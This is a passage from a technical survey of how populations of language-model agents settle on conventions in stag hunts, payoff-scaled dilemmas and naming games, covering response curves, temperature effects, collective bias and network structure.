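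In the main experiment, all agents revise their choices at the same time. This keeps the fitted rule reversible but changes the long-run shares, so the figure of 360,000 would not apply.

The argument assumes that an agent's influence depends on its current answer. In the fit, an agent loses its extra influence as soon as it changes to the wrong answer. If some agents were always more persuasive, regardless of their answer, the coupling would differ between the two directions and there would be no potential. This could also happen in the communities of 64 if GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash respond to each other with unequal strength. High predictive accuracy does not rule this out. Fitting the couplings separately for each model and each direction would show whether the responses are unequal.

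### Sampling temperature and precision

Temperature takes the place of 1/β when a language model draws its tokens. But in the measured curves, halving the temperature does not double β, and lowering the temperature does not bring the model toward the theory's zero-noise limit.

The curves that De Marzo and colleagues measured were nearly the same at temperatures of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. If the random draw of tokens were the main source of noise, β would have been five times as large at 0.2 as at 1.0. The noise probably comes from the prompts, since each list contains different random names in a different order, with the labels reshuffled. If the model answers each particular list almost deterministically, but some lists lead it to the minority label, the curve averaged over many lists has a gentle slope at any temperature. Such agents would still make mistakes at temperature zero as long as their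 prompts kept changing.

In De Nobili's experiment, raising the temperature shrank the field and the coupling at different rates, and the pattern differed between models. If a higher temperature only added noise, by dividing fixed scores by a larger number, both would shrink by the same factor. Temperature therefore also changes the balance between leaning and influence, as if the agents were playing a slightly different game at each setting.

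A task with known payoffs allows a more direct comparison. Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, told GPT-4o-mini the mix of colours in each of two boxes and the colour of a ball drawn from one of them, then asked which box the ball came from. Because the mixes were known, the researchers could calculate the probability that each answer was right. They fitted the logit rule to 400 such problems, with a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

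| Temperature | Fitted precision | Precision if proportional to 1 ÷ temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.93 | 8.93 |
| 0.5 | 13.25 | 17.86 |
| 0 | practically infinite | infinite |

Halving the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 raised precision by a factor of about 1.5, whereas the simple theory requires a factor of 2. If one box has a 55% chance of being right, the fitted rule picks it 86% of the time at temperature 1.0 and 93% at 0.5. Doubling the precision would give 97%. The simple theory assumes that the model's internal scores are proportional to expected payoffs. Huang and colleagues state this assumption, but their own results suggest that it holds only roughly.

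Precision also varies at a fixed temperature. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) ran every model in their main experiment at temperature 1.0. In a bluffing game, the fitted precision ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it was zero for all six models with usable data.

The models cooperated in about 90% of rounds, but a fitted precision of zero would mean they chose each action with equal probability. The payoff formula used in the fit favours defection in most rounds, so widespread cooperation pushed the estimate down to zero, the lowest value allowed. The estimate is evidence that the formula poorly describes what the models were pursuing, and it is little help in measuring how noisy their choices were. Even in the bluffing game, a fixed bluffing rate for each model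 predicted new choices at least as well as the logit rule.

The fitted precision, β, also depends on the scale of the payoffs. If a designer doubles all the payoffs in a game and the agents behave as before, β halves. A value from one game therefore cannot be used in another without adjusting for the size of the payoffs, and even then the agents may not respond to the new payoffs in the same way.

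Faulty records can produce a precision estimate that doesn't reflect the model's choices. The first release of the same study gave Kimi K2 a precision of 1.10 in the prisoner's dilemma. Pechon-Elkins and Chun later found that 78% of its answers were empty because the model had used up its token allowance on hidden reasoning, and that the software had recorded each empty answer as a defection. In an experiment on conventions, the same error would look like a strong field towards whichever option the software fills in.

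A response curve is thus safe to use only for the temperature and prompt at which it was measured, and the prompt can matter more. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun reworded the bluffing game without changing its payoffs, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate on low values rose from 8% to about 66%, while Claude Haiku's stayed at about 59%. In a small test of ten games per setting, Claude Haiku's rate varied between 50% and 65% at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0, with no clear trend.

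## Language models in games where one convention pays more

Groups that chose between *k* and *z* did equally well with either label. In a stag hunt, one convention pays more than the other. The theory predicts that, under both uniform mistakes and the logit rule, a large population with little noise will mostly follow the risk-dominant convention, even if the other pays more.

A direct test would change the payoffs so that the theory's prediction changes but the better-paying convention stays the same. If hare paid 2 instead of 3 in the running stag hunt, stag would still pay most, but it would also become risk-dominant, because it would average 2.5 against a partner equally likely to hunt either, compared with 2 for hare. Agents that pick the highest-paying convention would hunt stag in both games. Agents that behave as the theory assumes would mostly hunt hare in the original game and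 stag in the changed one.

The test also needs many agents that revise their choices repeatedly, some groups that start at each convention, and enough time for groups to switch conventions. If all groups choose freely in the first round, an experimenter cannot tell a convention that prevails in the long run from one the agents happened to start with.

### Stag hunts that need everyone

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, ran a stag hunt with four agents, each built on a different model. The cooperation rate was 0% without messages and 96.7% when each agent could first send the others one word. The messages were not binding and did not change the payoffs. Without messages, groups made up of two same-family pairs did better, cooperating 52.2% of the time.

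In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), four agents played the same game for five rounds and exchanged messages. An agent gets 3 for hunting hare, and 10 for hunting stag if all four hunt it and nothing otherwise. Agents chose stag 98% of the time in the first round and 85% in the fifth. That drift is towards the risk-dominant convention, but five rounds are too few to show where it would end. The wording of the prompt had a larger effect. When the prompt told agents that they could see only their two neighbours' messages, all four hunted stag in 5% of rounds. When the software hid the same messages without telling them, and the prompt left out the number of players, all four hunted stag in every round.

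*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) reports the largest of these stag hunts, in which ten copies of a small Qwen model played 20 rounds without messages. Hare paid 12, and stag paid 20 if all ten hunted it and nothing otherwise. Stag is the better choice for an agent only if it expects each of the other nine to hunt stag with a probability above 94%, compared with 67% in the four-player game. When all ten are hunting stag, one mistake makes hare the best reply for the other nine, but when all ten are hunting hare, nine must switch by mistake before stag becomes the best reply for the tenth.

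The theory therefore strongly favours hare, but the groups mostly hunted stag. Their total payoff, with early rounds weighted more heavily, averaged 2,082 when agents saw only a summary of the last round and 2,408 when they also saw everyone's past choices. All-hare would have earned about 1,540 and all-stag 2,566, so the hunt must have succeeded in at least 53% of the weighted rounds in the first case and 85% in the second. The prompt's statement that everyone earns "far more" when the group coordinates on stag probably contributed. In pilot runs, the model had also coordinated trivially when fewer than ten hunters were enough. A leaning this strong acts like a large field in a response curve and can outweigh the payoffs.

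The groups may also have kept hunting stag after a hunt failed. With a 1% error rate, a run of 200 choices has an 87% chance of at least one error, and agents that always made the best reply to the last round would then all switch to hare. Language models do not always respond that way. In another condition, El Mir and colleagues made one of the four agents hunt hare in every round, so a stag hunt could never succeed. From the second round on, the others still chose stag 27–43% of the time. Mixtral and DeepSeek agents switched permanently to hare in every trial, while Qwen and Llama agents usually did not.

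### Corrupted reports

Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, studied stag hunts in which agents could not trust what they saw. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.1-8B, in groups of two, three or five copies of the same model. Each group played at most four rounds, and agents chose in turn after reading earlier public reports. The software secretly reversed some agents' choices, both in the public record and when calculating payoffs.

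In the main setting, at least three of five agents had to hunt stag. The table compares how often the agents' original choices would have reached that number with how often the reversed choices did.

| Share of agents with reversed choices | Success by original choices | Success by public choices |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 97% |
| 80% | 78% | 12% |

Most of the collapse therefore comes directly from the software's reversals. If all five agents choose stag and the software reverses four of those choices, only one stag hunter remains. But the agents also responded to the reports. They were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag when all earlier reports were of stag than when none were.

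The high rate of stag hunting is no evidence against stochastic stability. Agents earn 4 from a successful stag hunt, nothing from a failed one, and 2 from hare. Liu, Dalton and colleagues call all-hare risk-dominant, but an agent that expects each of the other four to choose stag with probability 50% expects 2.75 from stag, more than the 2 from hare. Leaving all-hare takes two mistakes and leaving all-stag takes three, so uniform mistakes favour stag, as does the logit rule. The two conventions would compete as in the running example only if a successful stag hunt required at least four of the five agents. The prompt also includes an instruction to help the group reach the "best equilibrium".

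### Whose payoff the agents pursue

Predictions based on risk dominance also depend on which payoffs guide the agents' choices. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a game in which each of two agents can either answer a local question for a reward of 0.35 or, at a cost, investigate the other's task for a hidden danger and send a warning. If both investigate and then decide correctly, each earns 0.65 minus the cost, which is more than the local reward whenever the cost is below 0.30.

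If its partner were equally likely to investigate or answer locally, an agent that counted only its own reward would do better to answer locally, whatever the cost of investigating. An agent that counted the pair's average reward would do better to investigate at any cost below 0.30. GPT-5.6 Sol investigated 99% of the time at a cost of 0.15, 70% at 0.30 and 4% at 0.40, which fits an agent that counts the pair's average reward. Claude Fable 5 investigated 56% of the time at no cost and only 6% at 0.15. Each game was a single episode, so these figures describe first choices.

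### A mediator that learns when to step in

Liu, Riemer and colleagues (*Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games*, ICML 2026) found that language-model populations often settle on equilibria with low total payoffs without help. They used reinforcement learning to train a controller that decides when to intervene, rewarding it only for the group's welfare. In classical matrix games, the controller achieved higher welfare than either never intervening or always intervening, and it matched middling handwritten mediators without being tuned for each game. It intervened mostly in games where agents had trouble coordinating. It worked poorly with prompts unlike those it was trained on.

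According to IBM Research's longer abstract, removing the content from the messages lowered welfare under the trained controller but not under constant intervention. The best handwritten mediator still did better in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

A low-welfare equilibrium need not be the risk-dominant one of two conventions. Mutual defection in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, has low welfare and is the only equilibrium. The finding is compatible with the theory but does not test it.

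Occasional intervention can still greatly change the share of time a population spends at each convention in the long run. Twenty hunters at β = 2 take about 470 revisions each to leave all-stag. If a mediator always brought them back within ten more revisions each, they would spend about 98% of the time near all-stag instead of almost none.

### Multiplying all the payoffs

Under the logit rule, multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, so choices should become more predictable. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) provides data on this from a prisoner's dilemma rather than a stag hunt. Two copies of a model played ten rounds and tried to keep their penalties low. Each received a penalty of 6 if both defected and 2 if both cooperated, while a lone defector received 0 and a lone cooperator 10.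 The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and recorded 200,000 choices in five languages.

| Model | Range of cooperation rates | Change as penalties grow |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37–45% | falls, then recovers |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44–68% | rises, then levels off |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68–87% | stays high |
| Qwen3 235B | 40–49% | falls slightly |
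| Grok 4.20 | 27–91% | rises steeply |

An agent that applied the logit rule to one round at a time with β = 1 would cooperate almost half the time at the smallest payoff scale and almost never at the largest, but no model did this. In a repeated game, cooperating may raise later payoffs, so choices that depend more strongly on payoffs could mean more cooperation, as with Grok. Even then, the rule would make choices nearly certain when payoffs are 100,000 times larger. Claude Haiku rarely settled into always cooperating or always defecting, so its average does not simply combine two groups of predictable agents.

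The gap between a model's highest and lowest cooperation rates also depended on the language. For each model, it was about twice as large in some languages as in others, and for four of the five models it was largest in English. Part of the difference may come from wording, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but asked agents to maximise a reward. Cooperation changed most when payoffs were small, so a stag hunt experiment should avoid fractional payoffs.

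### Instructions about risk

Instructions can also have unexpected effects. At the two smallest payoff scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt described them as selfish than when it described them as cooperative. An experimenter who wants risk-averse agents therefore has to check their choices rather than rely on the prompt.

*The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) tested four open models on all 144 two-player, two-option games in which each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4. Telling the models to avoid risk, avoid losses or secure the best worst case changed choice rates by 31 to 33 percentage points on average in games where only one option fit the instruction. Choices usually shifted toward that option, but the effect varied between models.

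Without such instructions, three of the models roughly followed a logit rule that compares the options' average payoffs, assuming the partner is equally likely to choose either one. Risk dominance is based on the same comparison. The fitted precision was about 2, so the models chose an option about 88% of the time when its average payoff was one rank higher. This supports the theory's account of a first choice, but each game lasted only one round.

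*LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (Justus and Baber, 2025) tested how instructions about risk affect language models' choices in a stag hunt on a grid, where a shared stag is worth 5 and a hare 1. In one example, adding "You are risk averse" changed the answer from stag to hare, though the payoffs and distances stayed the same. The models judged 15 fixed positions, so they never responded to a partner's earlier choices. Mohammadi and colleagues proved that sufficient risk aversion makes the safer convention win in the long run, but applying that result requires knowing the models' whole response curve.

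### Short play and long-run selection

None of these experiments measures long-run selection. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) covers far more models, 25 in 38 games, but also uses short games between pairs.

| Study | Largest group | Rounds per game | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilami and Heydari | 10 | 20 | short play |
| Malenfant | 10 | 1 | single episodes, mostly in pairs |
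| El Mir and colleagues | 6 | 5 | short play with messages |
| Liu, Dalton and colleagues | 5 | up to 4 | short play with reversed choices |
| Han and colleagues | 2 | 10 | short play, prisoner's dilemma |
| Affonso | 2 | 5–20 | short play |
| Ferraz and colleagues | 2 | 1 | first choices |
| Justus and Baber | 2 | 1 | first choices |

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses payoffs from a group game to calculate which model would spread in the long run if agents imitated successful ones. When the population has only enough agents for one game, selection favours Qwen3-235B, which contributes least. At moderate and high risk, selection favours Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead once the population reaches seven or eight agents. This is selection between models, whereas stochastic stability concerns the conventions of agents that keep revising their choices.

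### The smallest direct test

One model, five agents and the two stag hunts with hare worth 3 or 2 would be enough for a first test. Each agent would see only how many of the other four hunt stag. The options would have neutral names that the software reshuffles, and the prompt would not describe either option as better. The prompt also should not reveal which round is last, because in Affonso's cooperation games Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten.

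1. Ask the model 1,000 times for its choice at each count of stag hunters, from zero to four, in both games. These 10,000 answers give two response curves, and the product of the odds along each curve gives the favoured convention without assuming the logit rule.
2. Start groups at all-stag and at all-hare in both games. Let one random agent revise at a time, and record how long the group spends at each count.
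3. Repeat the runs with agents that remember recent rounds, since the formula based on counts no longer applies to them.

If the model followed the logit rule with β = 1.5, the memoryless groups would behave as follows:

| Hare pays | Time at all-hare | Time at all-stag | Revisions, stag to hare | Revisions, hare to stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 2.1% | 91 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 91% | 3,000 | 91 |

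A run of 31,000 revisions would then contain about ten round trips. Four such runs, one for each combination of game and starting point, would take 124,000 model calls, compared with about 216,000 in Ilami and Heydari's whole study.

Larger groups are also feasible, since deCurto and deZarza have run language-model societies of up to 80 agents. With 20 agents, β = 1.5 and hare worth 3, groups that start at all-stag would need about 26 revisions each before most agents hunted hare. Groups that start at all-hare would almost certainly stay there. Comparing the two starting points would therefore show the direction of selection without having to observe a group switch from hare back to stag.

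The model might never make some of the mistakes needed to switch conventions. If it chose stag in all 1,000 queries where the other four hunt stag, its true error rate would probably be below 0.3%, and the runs might contain no switches. The experimenter could then set only upper limits on the probabilities of the rare mistakes, and would need more queries or a game with smaller payoff differences to determine which convention wins.

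## Language models agreeing on a name

In a stag hunt, the payoffs may explain why agents favour one convention. When all conventions have equal payoffs, as in the naming game, any favourite must come from how the agents choose. The naming game rewards random pairs for saying the same word and offers no reward for group-wide agreement. Centola and Baronchelli's experiment used a naming game in which people named faces, and researchers have since run similar games with language models.

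### Ten letters and 24 agents

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, used groups of 24 agents, all running on the same model. Each interaction has four steps:

1. The software draws two agents at random and gives each a list of ten letters in random order.
2. Each agent picks a letter without seeing the other's choice.
3. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ.
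4. Each agent adds both choices and the payoff to its record, which holds its last five interactions.

The prompt gives each player the goal of maximising its own points and does not mention a wider group. Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed on a single letter by round 15. Llama 2 groups took longer. In further tests, groups of up to 200 agents reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

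With the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, the letter that single agents with empty records overwhelmingly picked. With the ten-letter list, which left out A, single Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents had no significant preference in their first choice, but their groups still settled on some letters more often than others. This is collective bias, a population's tendency to settle on one of several equally good conventions more often than its members' initial leanings imply.

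The ten-letter evidence is limited, with only 20 to 40 runs per model, so Ashery and colleagues also tried a list of just Q and M. None of the four models significantly favoured either letter in 5,000 or more first choices, yet groups of every model favoured one. For Llama 3.1, the researchers traced where the preference for M came from:

| Choice | Average chance of M |
|---|---|
| First, with an empty record | 50.8% |
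| Second | 48.7% |
| Third | 56.3% |

After one interaction, agents nearly always repeat a letter that matched and switch after a mismatch, so they treat the two letters almost alike. They treat the letters differently when the record is mixed. An agent that played M and saw Q, then played Q and saw M, picks M 85% of the time. When the letters are swapped throughout that record, it picks Q only 45% of the time. The two percentages would be equal if the agent treated the letters as interchangeable.

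A model can therefore show no preference in its first choice and still favour one label later, because the bias is in how it responds to experience. To show that a model is neutral, an experimenter would also have to compare its answers to records that are identical except that the labels are swapped.

### A table of 1,365 records

Running thousands of live agents is expensive. For *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint and three co-authors replaced the live model with a table of its choice probabilities. There are two words, so an interaction can have four outcomes, and there are 4<sup>*h*</sup> possible records of *h* interactions. For records of zero to five interactions, this gives

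1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 records.

The researchers put each record into a prompt, read the model's internal scores for the two words, and converted them to probabilities at temperature 0.5. They did this for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, using eleven word pairs linked to social stereotypes, such as man/woman and short/tall. The payoffs were again +100 and −50.

They checked the method on Phi-4 with a memory of three interactions, using 1,000 written answers for each of the 64 full records. The written answers differed from the table at the 5% significance level for four of the 64 records, about as many as chance would produce. Groups of live agents also settled on each word about as often as the simulated groups did.

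Even with the table, nobody can solve the Markov chain directly. For 24 agents with full records, it has more than 10<sup>48</sup> states, and because records drop their oldest entry, the process is not reversible. Flint and colleagues therefore simulated it for up to 1,000 rounds per run. Each round has as many interactions as agents, so each agent plays about twice.

### Amplified, induced and reversed bias

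In groups of 24, interaction changed the agents' initial leanings in three ways. Both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 provide an example of each:

| Words | First choice of a single agent | What groups favour | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, Mexican | leans towards Mexican | Mexican, more strongly | amplification |
| White, African | neutral | African | induction |
| straight, gay | leans towards straight | gay | reversal |

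The classical naming-game model, in which each agent has a fixed bias, produces only amplification. Induction and reversal require agents whose bias depends on what they remember.

The direction also depends on the model. For "her" and "his", all four models made nearly the same first choices, but QwQ and Phi-4 groups favoured "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups favoured "his". A model's first choices are therefore not enough to predict the group's convention. The effects persisted when the researchers changed the memory length, the temperature or the relative size of reward and penalty.

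### Why larger groups become predictable

For GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of agreements on "African" rises with group size:

| Number of agents | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements on "African" | 59.9% | 72.0% | 98.1% | 100% |

The 2025 preprint gave 62.6% for three agents and the same figures for the other sizes. Within each combination of model and word pair, the same word wins whenever the group agrees, provided the group is large enough. Llama groups choosing between "short" and "tall" need two agents for this, while QwQ groups choosing between "Black" and "White" need about 10,000.

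To explain this, Flint and colleagues derived an equation for an infinitely large population, in which chance fluctuations cancel out. Let *x*<sub>*k*</sub> be the share of agents with record *k*. Then

rate of change of *x*<sub>*k*</sub> = −*x*<sub>*k*</sub> + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *x*<sub>*i*</sub> *x*<sub>*j*</sub> P<sub>*k*</sub>(*i*, *j*).

Each agent has one interaction per unit of time on average. The first term counts agents with record *k* whose record changes at their next interaction. The double sum counts arrivals at record *k*. An agent with record *i* meets one with record *j* at rate *x*<sub>*i*</sub>*x*<sub>*j*</sub>, and P<sub>*k*</sub>(*i*, *j*) is the chance that the first agent then has record *k*. For example, if the two agents say a given word with probabilities *q*<sub>*i*</sub> and *q*<sub>*j*</sub>, the first agent records a match on that word with probability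 *q*<sub>*i*</sub>*q*<sub>*j*</sub>. Physicists call this a mean-field equation because each agent responds to the population average.

A smaller example shows how such an equation can favour one word. Suppose agents remember only the last three words they heard. They say A if at least two of the three were A, say A 10% of the time if only one was, and never say it otherwise. If a share *a* of all remembered words is A, the chance that an agent says A is

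*a*³ + 3*a*²(1 − *a*) + 0.1 × 3*a*(1 − *a*)².

Subtracting *a* gives *a*(1 − *a*)(1.7*a* − 0.7). This is positive when *a* is above 0.7 ÷ 1.7, or 41%, so A spreads from any higher starting share and dies out from any lower one. A convention's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. Both conventions are stable here, but A has the larger basin.

This one rule can produce all three effects. If each word in the agents' initial memories is A with probability 60%, a large population always settles on A, which amplifies the initial leaning. At 50%, it still settles on A, so the bias is induced. At 45%, the agents lean towards B at first but the population still settles on A, which reverses the initial leaning.

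In small groups, chance can put the starting share on the other side of the threshold. Ten agents have 30 remembered words in total. If each word is equally likely to start as A or B, the share of A starts below 41% in 18% of groups of ten, but in only 0.1% of groups of 100. Later random choices also affect small groups more than large ones.

The researchers tested whether each convention is stable, meaning that it withstands small disturbances. In the 2025 preprint's figures, both words are stable in all eleven pairs for GPT-4o and Phi-4, so although a large population always reaches one word, the other could also last. For Llama, both words are stable in only two pairs. Neither "less" nor "more" is stable for Llama, and large groups choosing between them never agree.

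### The convention a group reaches first

The payoffs cannot explain why one word wins. An agent that expects its partner to say either word with equal probability earns 25 points on average whichever word it picks, so neither convention is risk-dominant or payoff-dominant. If the agents followed the logit rule or made uniform mistakes, both conventions would be stochastically stable, and a group of any size would spend equal time in each. The observed bias comes from the revision rule, which treats the two words differently.

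Each simulation run starts with empty records and stops once at least 98% of the last 3*N* interactions succeeded, where *N* is the number of agents. The figure of 98.1% for 100 agents is therefore the share of runs that reached "African" first, not the long-run share of time that one group would spend on that word if it kept playing.

In the mean-field theory, full agreement is absorbing, which means that a population can never leave it. When every agent's record contains only "African", every agent says "African" with certainty, and the same is true of "White". With two absorbing states, the chain has no unique stationary distribution, so stochastic stability does not apply.

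*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that a shared behaviour is a norm only if similar groups can settle on different behaviours. The letters in the experiment by Ashery and colleagues meet this criterion, though only weakly because of the collective bias. A word that large groups always choose does not meet it, even if the other word would also be stable. That word can still be a convention, like driving on the right, if the other word would also have worked. An experimenter can test this by starting groups with records full of the other word.

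### What a little noise would change

Full agreement is only approximately absorbing, because the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero. The approximation improves as the gap between the scores grows. At temperature 0.5, if the agreed word's score is 10 higher, the other word has a probability of exp(−20), or about two in a billion. A group of 1,000 agents making 2,000 choices per round would choose the other word about once every 240,000 rounds, so a simulation of 1,000 rounds would almost certainly never show it.

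With a lead of 3, the probability is exp(−6), or 0.25%, and the same group would slip about five times per round. Those slips would cause only 0.5% of interactions to fail, so the group would still meet the 98% rule for agreement. Meeting the stopping rule therefore doesn't show whether a convention is absorbing or one that the group might eventually leave.

Groups of language models sometimes abandon a name they have all agreed on. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro and colleagues gave the same choice tables to 10,000 agents whose records contained only one word. Llama groups abandoned "short" in at least half of the runs without outside pressure, and on networks with limited links they also abandoned "her". These changes would be impossible if agents with uniform records always repeated their word. Both words are listed as stable in the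 preprint's figures, but that calculation assumes that full agreement is exactly self-sustaining. Ashery and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 groups spontaneously abandoned the weaker of their two letters.

If agents' mistakes can move a group from either convention to the other, the share of time it spends at each in the long run depends on how long each convention lasts. Suppose 98% of new groups reach A first, but groups at A switch to B after 1,000 rounds on average, while groups at B switch back after a million. A group would then spend 99.9% of its time at B in the long run, although simulations that stop at the first agreement would end at A 98% of the time.

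The word with the larger basin does not necessarily last longer. The path a group takes from an empty record depends on how agents respond to mixed records. How long a convention lasts also depends on how often agents slip when everyone agrees and how they react to the first few slips. The table gives all these probabilities. For small groups, researchers could estimate how long each convention lasts by starting simulations with everyone agreed on it and timing the switch to another. In large groups with two stable words and rare slips, the wait would grow exponentially with group size, as it does for a crowd of hunters, so the first convention could easily last longer than the agents' model stays in use.

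### Random drift and weak bias

Groups can agree on a word without payoffs or any preference. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) studied a naming game without rewards, in which a randomly chosen agent names an object and another adds the name to its memory. When GPT-4o agents chose between "Dog" and "Cat", different groups of eight settled on different names, but groups of 800 consistently settled on "Cat".

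Tanaka explains this with a simple model. Each agent has a probability of saying each label, and a listener moves its probabilities a fraction α of the way towards the label it hears. If the first speaker says "Cat", the listener becomes more likely to say "Cat" to someone else, so an arbitrary choice becomes evidence for others. Tanaka calls this memetic drift, by analogy with genetic drift, in which a gene variant spreads by chance. If speakers could pass on their exact probabilities instead of one sampled label, an evenly split population would stay evenly split.

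One interaction changes the population's average probability by at most α/*N*, so chance has less influence in a large group. A small bias acts in the same direction every time. If the bias multiplies a speaker's odds of saying "Cat" by exp(*h*), the chance that "Cat" wins from an even start is approximately

1 ÷ [1 + exp(−*Nh*/α)].

Bias begins to dominate when *N* is around α/*h*. With α = 0.2 and *h* = 0.01 (a 1% increase in the odds), this happens at about 20 agents. At these values, "cat" wins 60% of the time in groups of eight, 73% in groups of 20 and 99.3% in groups of 100.

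This model has no tipping point, because agents copy labels in proportion to how often they hear them. The results for "White" and "African" allow a rough comparison with the basin explanation. The table shows what each explanation predicts for other population sizes when fitted to the measured share for ten agents. The tipping-point estimate assumes that early luck decides the outcome and that random fluctuations shrink in proportion to 1/√*N*.

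| Agents | Measured | Drift formula | Tipping-point estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 57% | 63% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 72% | 72% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 99.99% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The difference is clearest for 100 agents. About 2% of groups settled on "White", whereas the drift formula implies less than 0.01%. The tipping-point estimate of 3% is much closer, which fits the finding that both words are stable for GPT-4o.

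Agreement time also grows differently with population size in the two processes. In Tanaka's model, the number of rounds a neutral population needs to agree grows in proportion to its size, and experiments with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 came close to this. In the games with rewards, the most common agreement time grew only with the logarithm of population size, probably because those agents amplify an existing majority instead of copying labels in proportion to their frequency.

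### Fixed partners can change the winner

In all these games, any agent can meet any other. Passaro and colleagues also placed up to 100,000 agents on networks that limited who could meet whom. In 42 combinations of model and word pair, every group agreed on a word, whatever the network. In 40 of those combinations, the same word usually won on every network.

The two exceptions involved GPT-4o. When any two agents could meet, "she" beat "he" in 95% of groups of 1,000 and in all larger groups. On a random network where each agent had four fixed partners, "he" won in 71% of groups of 1,000, 95% of groups of 10,000 and all groups of 100,000. The winner between "tall" and "short" also changed with the network. The reversals become stronger in larger populations, so they are not an effect of chance in small groups.

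The mean-field equation can predict the wrong winner on a network where each agent has four fixed partners. Repeated meetings between the same partners must be the reason, because if the software redrew the network before every interaction, every pair would be equally likely to meet, just as in a fully mixed population. With fixed partners, neighbours' records become correlated, but the equation multiplies *x*<sub>*i*</sub> by *x*<sub>*j*</sub>, which assumes that the records of two agents who meet are independent.

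Fixed partners can make agreement possible. Groups of 1,000 or more Llama agents never agreed on "old" or "young" when any agent could be paired with any other, but they always agreed when each agent had four fixed partners. Reshuffling the partners prevented agreement. With "less" and "more", only 10% of groups of 1,000 agreed when agents had four fixed partners, and no larger groups did.

Agreement usually took longer on sparse networks, up to 12 times as long for QwQ. With 16 partners per agent, it took at most 1.8 times as long as with full mixing.

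For hunters following the logit rule, giving everyone the same number of neighbours did not change the long-run ratio between the two conventions. The reversals for GPT-4o do not contradict this, because GPT-4o agents have memories and do not follow that rule, and the simulations record only the first agreement. But the reversals mean that a designer cannot use results from a fully mixed population to predict which word agents will agree on in a sparse network.

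### Two acceptance rates

De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, studied a version of the naming game in which each agent keeps a list of words. A speaker picks a word from its list, or draws one from 10,000 English words if the list is empty. The software then prompts the listener's model to decide whether to add the word. If the model outputs yes, both agents delete all their other words. If it outputs no, the listener adds the word unless it already has it.

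A listener accepts a word already on its list with probability *r* and an unfamiliar word with probability *f*. In the classical game, *r* = 1 and *f* = 0.

Suppose only A and B remain, and define A's lead as the number of agents that know only A minus the number that know only B. The lead can change in either direction when an agent that knows only A meets one that knows both:

1. If the agent that knows only A speaks, the other accepts with probability *r* and deletes B. The lead grows by *r* on average.
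2. If the agent that knows both speaks, it says A half the time. The listener accepts with probability *r*, and the speaker deletes B. This adds *r*/2 on average.
3. The other half of the time, it says B. If the listener accepts, both agents keep only B and the lead falls by 3. If not, the listener adds B to its list and the lead falls by 1. The average loss is ½ × [3*f* + (1 − *f*)], or (1 + 2*f*)/2.

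Adding the results for the two speaking orders gives (3*r* − 2*f* − 1)/2. Meetings with agents that know only B have the opposite effect, and the remaining types of meeting cancel out. A small lead therefore tends to grow if

3*r* − 2*f* − 1 > 0.

If listeners never accept unfamiliar words, they must accept familiar ones more than a third of the time. That threshold rises to two thirds if they accept unfamiliar words half the time, because accepting an unfamiliar word can erase the leading word from a list.

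The researchers measured both rates in groups of 150 agents:

| Model and temperature | *r* | *f* | 3*r* − 2*f* − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 0.05 to 2.0 | about 1 | about 0 | about 2 |
| Phi-3 14B, 0.05 | 0.75 | about 0 | 1.25 |
| Phi-3 14B, 2.0 | 0.30 | about 0 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2.0, early in the run | 0.55 | 0.50 | −0.35 |

Groups still reached agreement at temperature 2.0. For Llama, *f* fell during the run, so the condition became easier to meet. For Phi-3, the value is only slightly negative, and chance can bring a finite group to agreement even when the average motion does not. De Nobili and colleagues suggest looking for lasting disagreement in larger Phi-3 groups.

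The condition is also a poor predictor of how quickly groups agree when many words are in use. Phi-3 meets it comfortably at temperature 0.05, but its groups were slowest at that temperature. Agents accumulated as many as 34 words each on average, and some runs ended without agreement.

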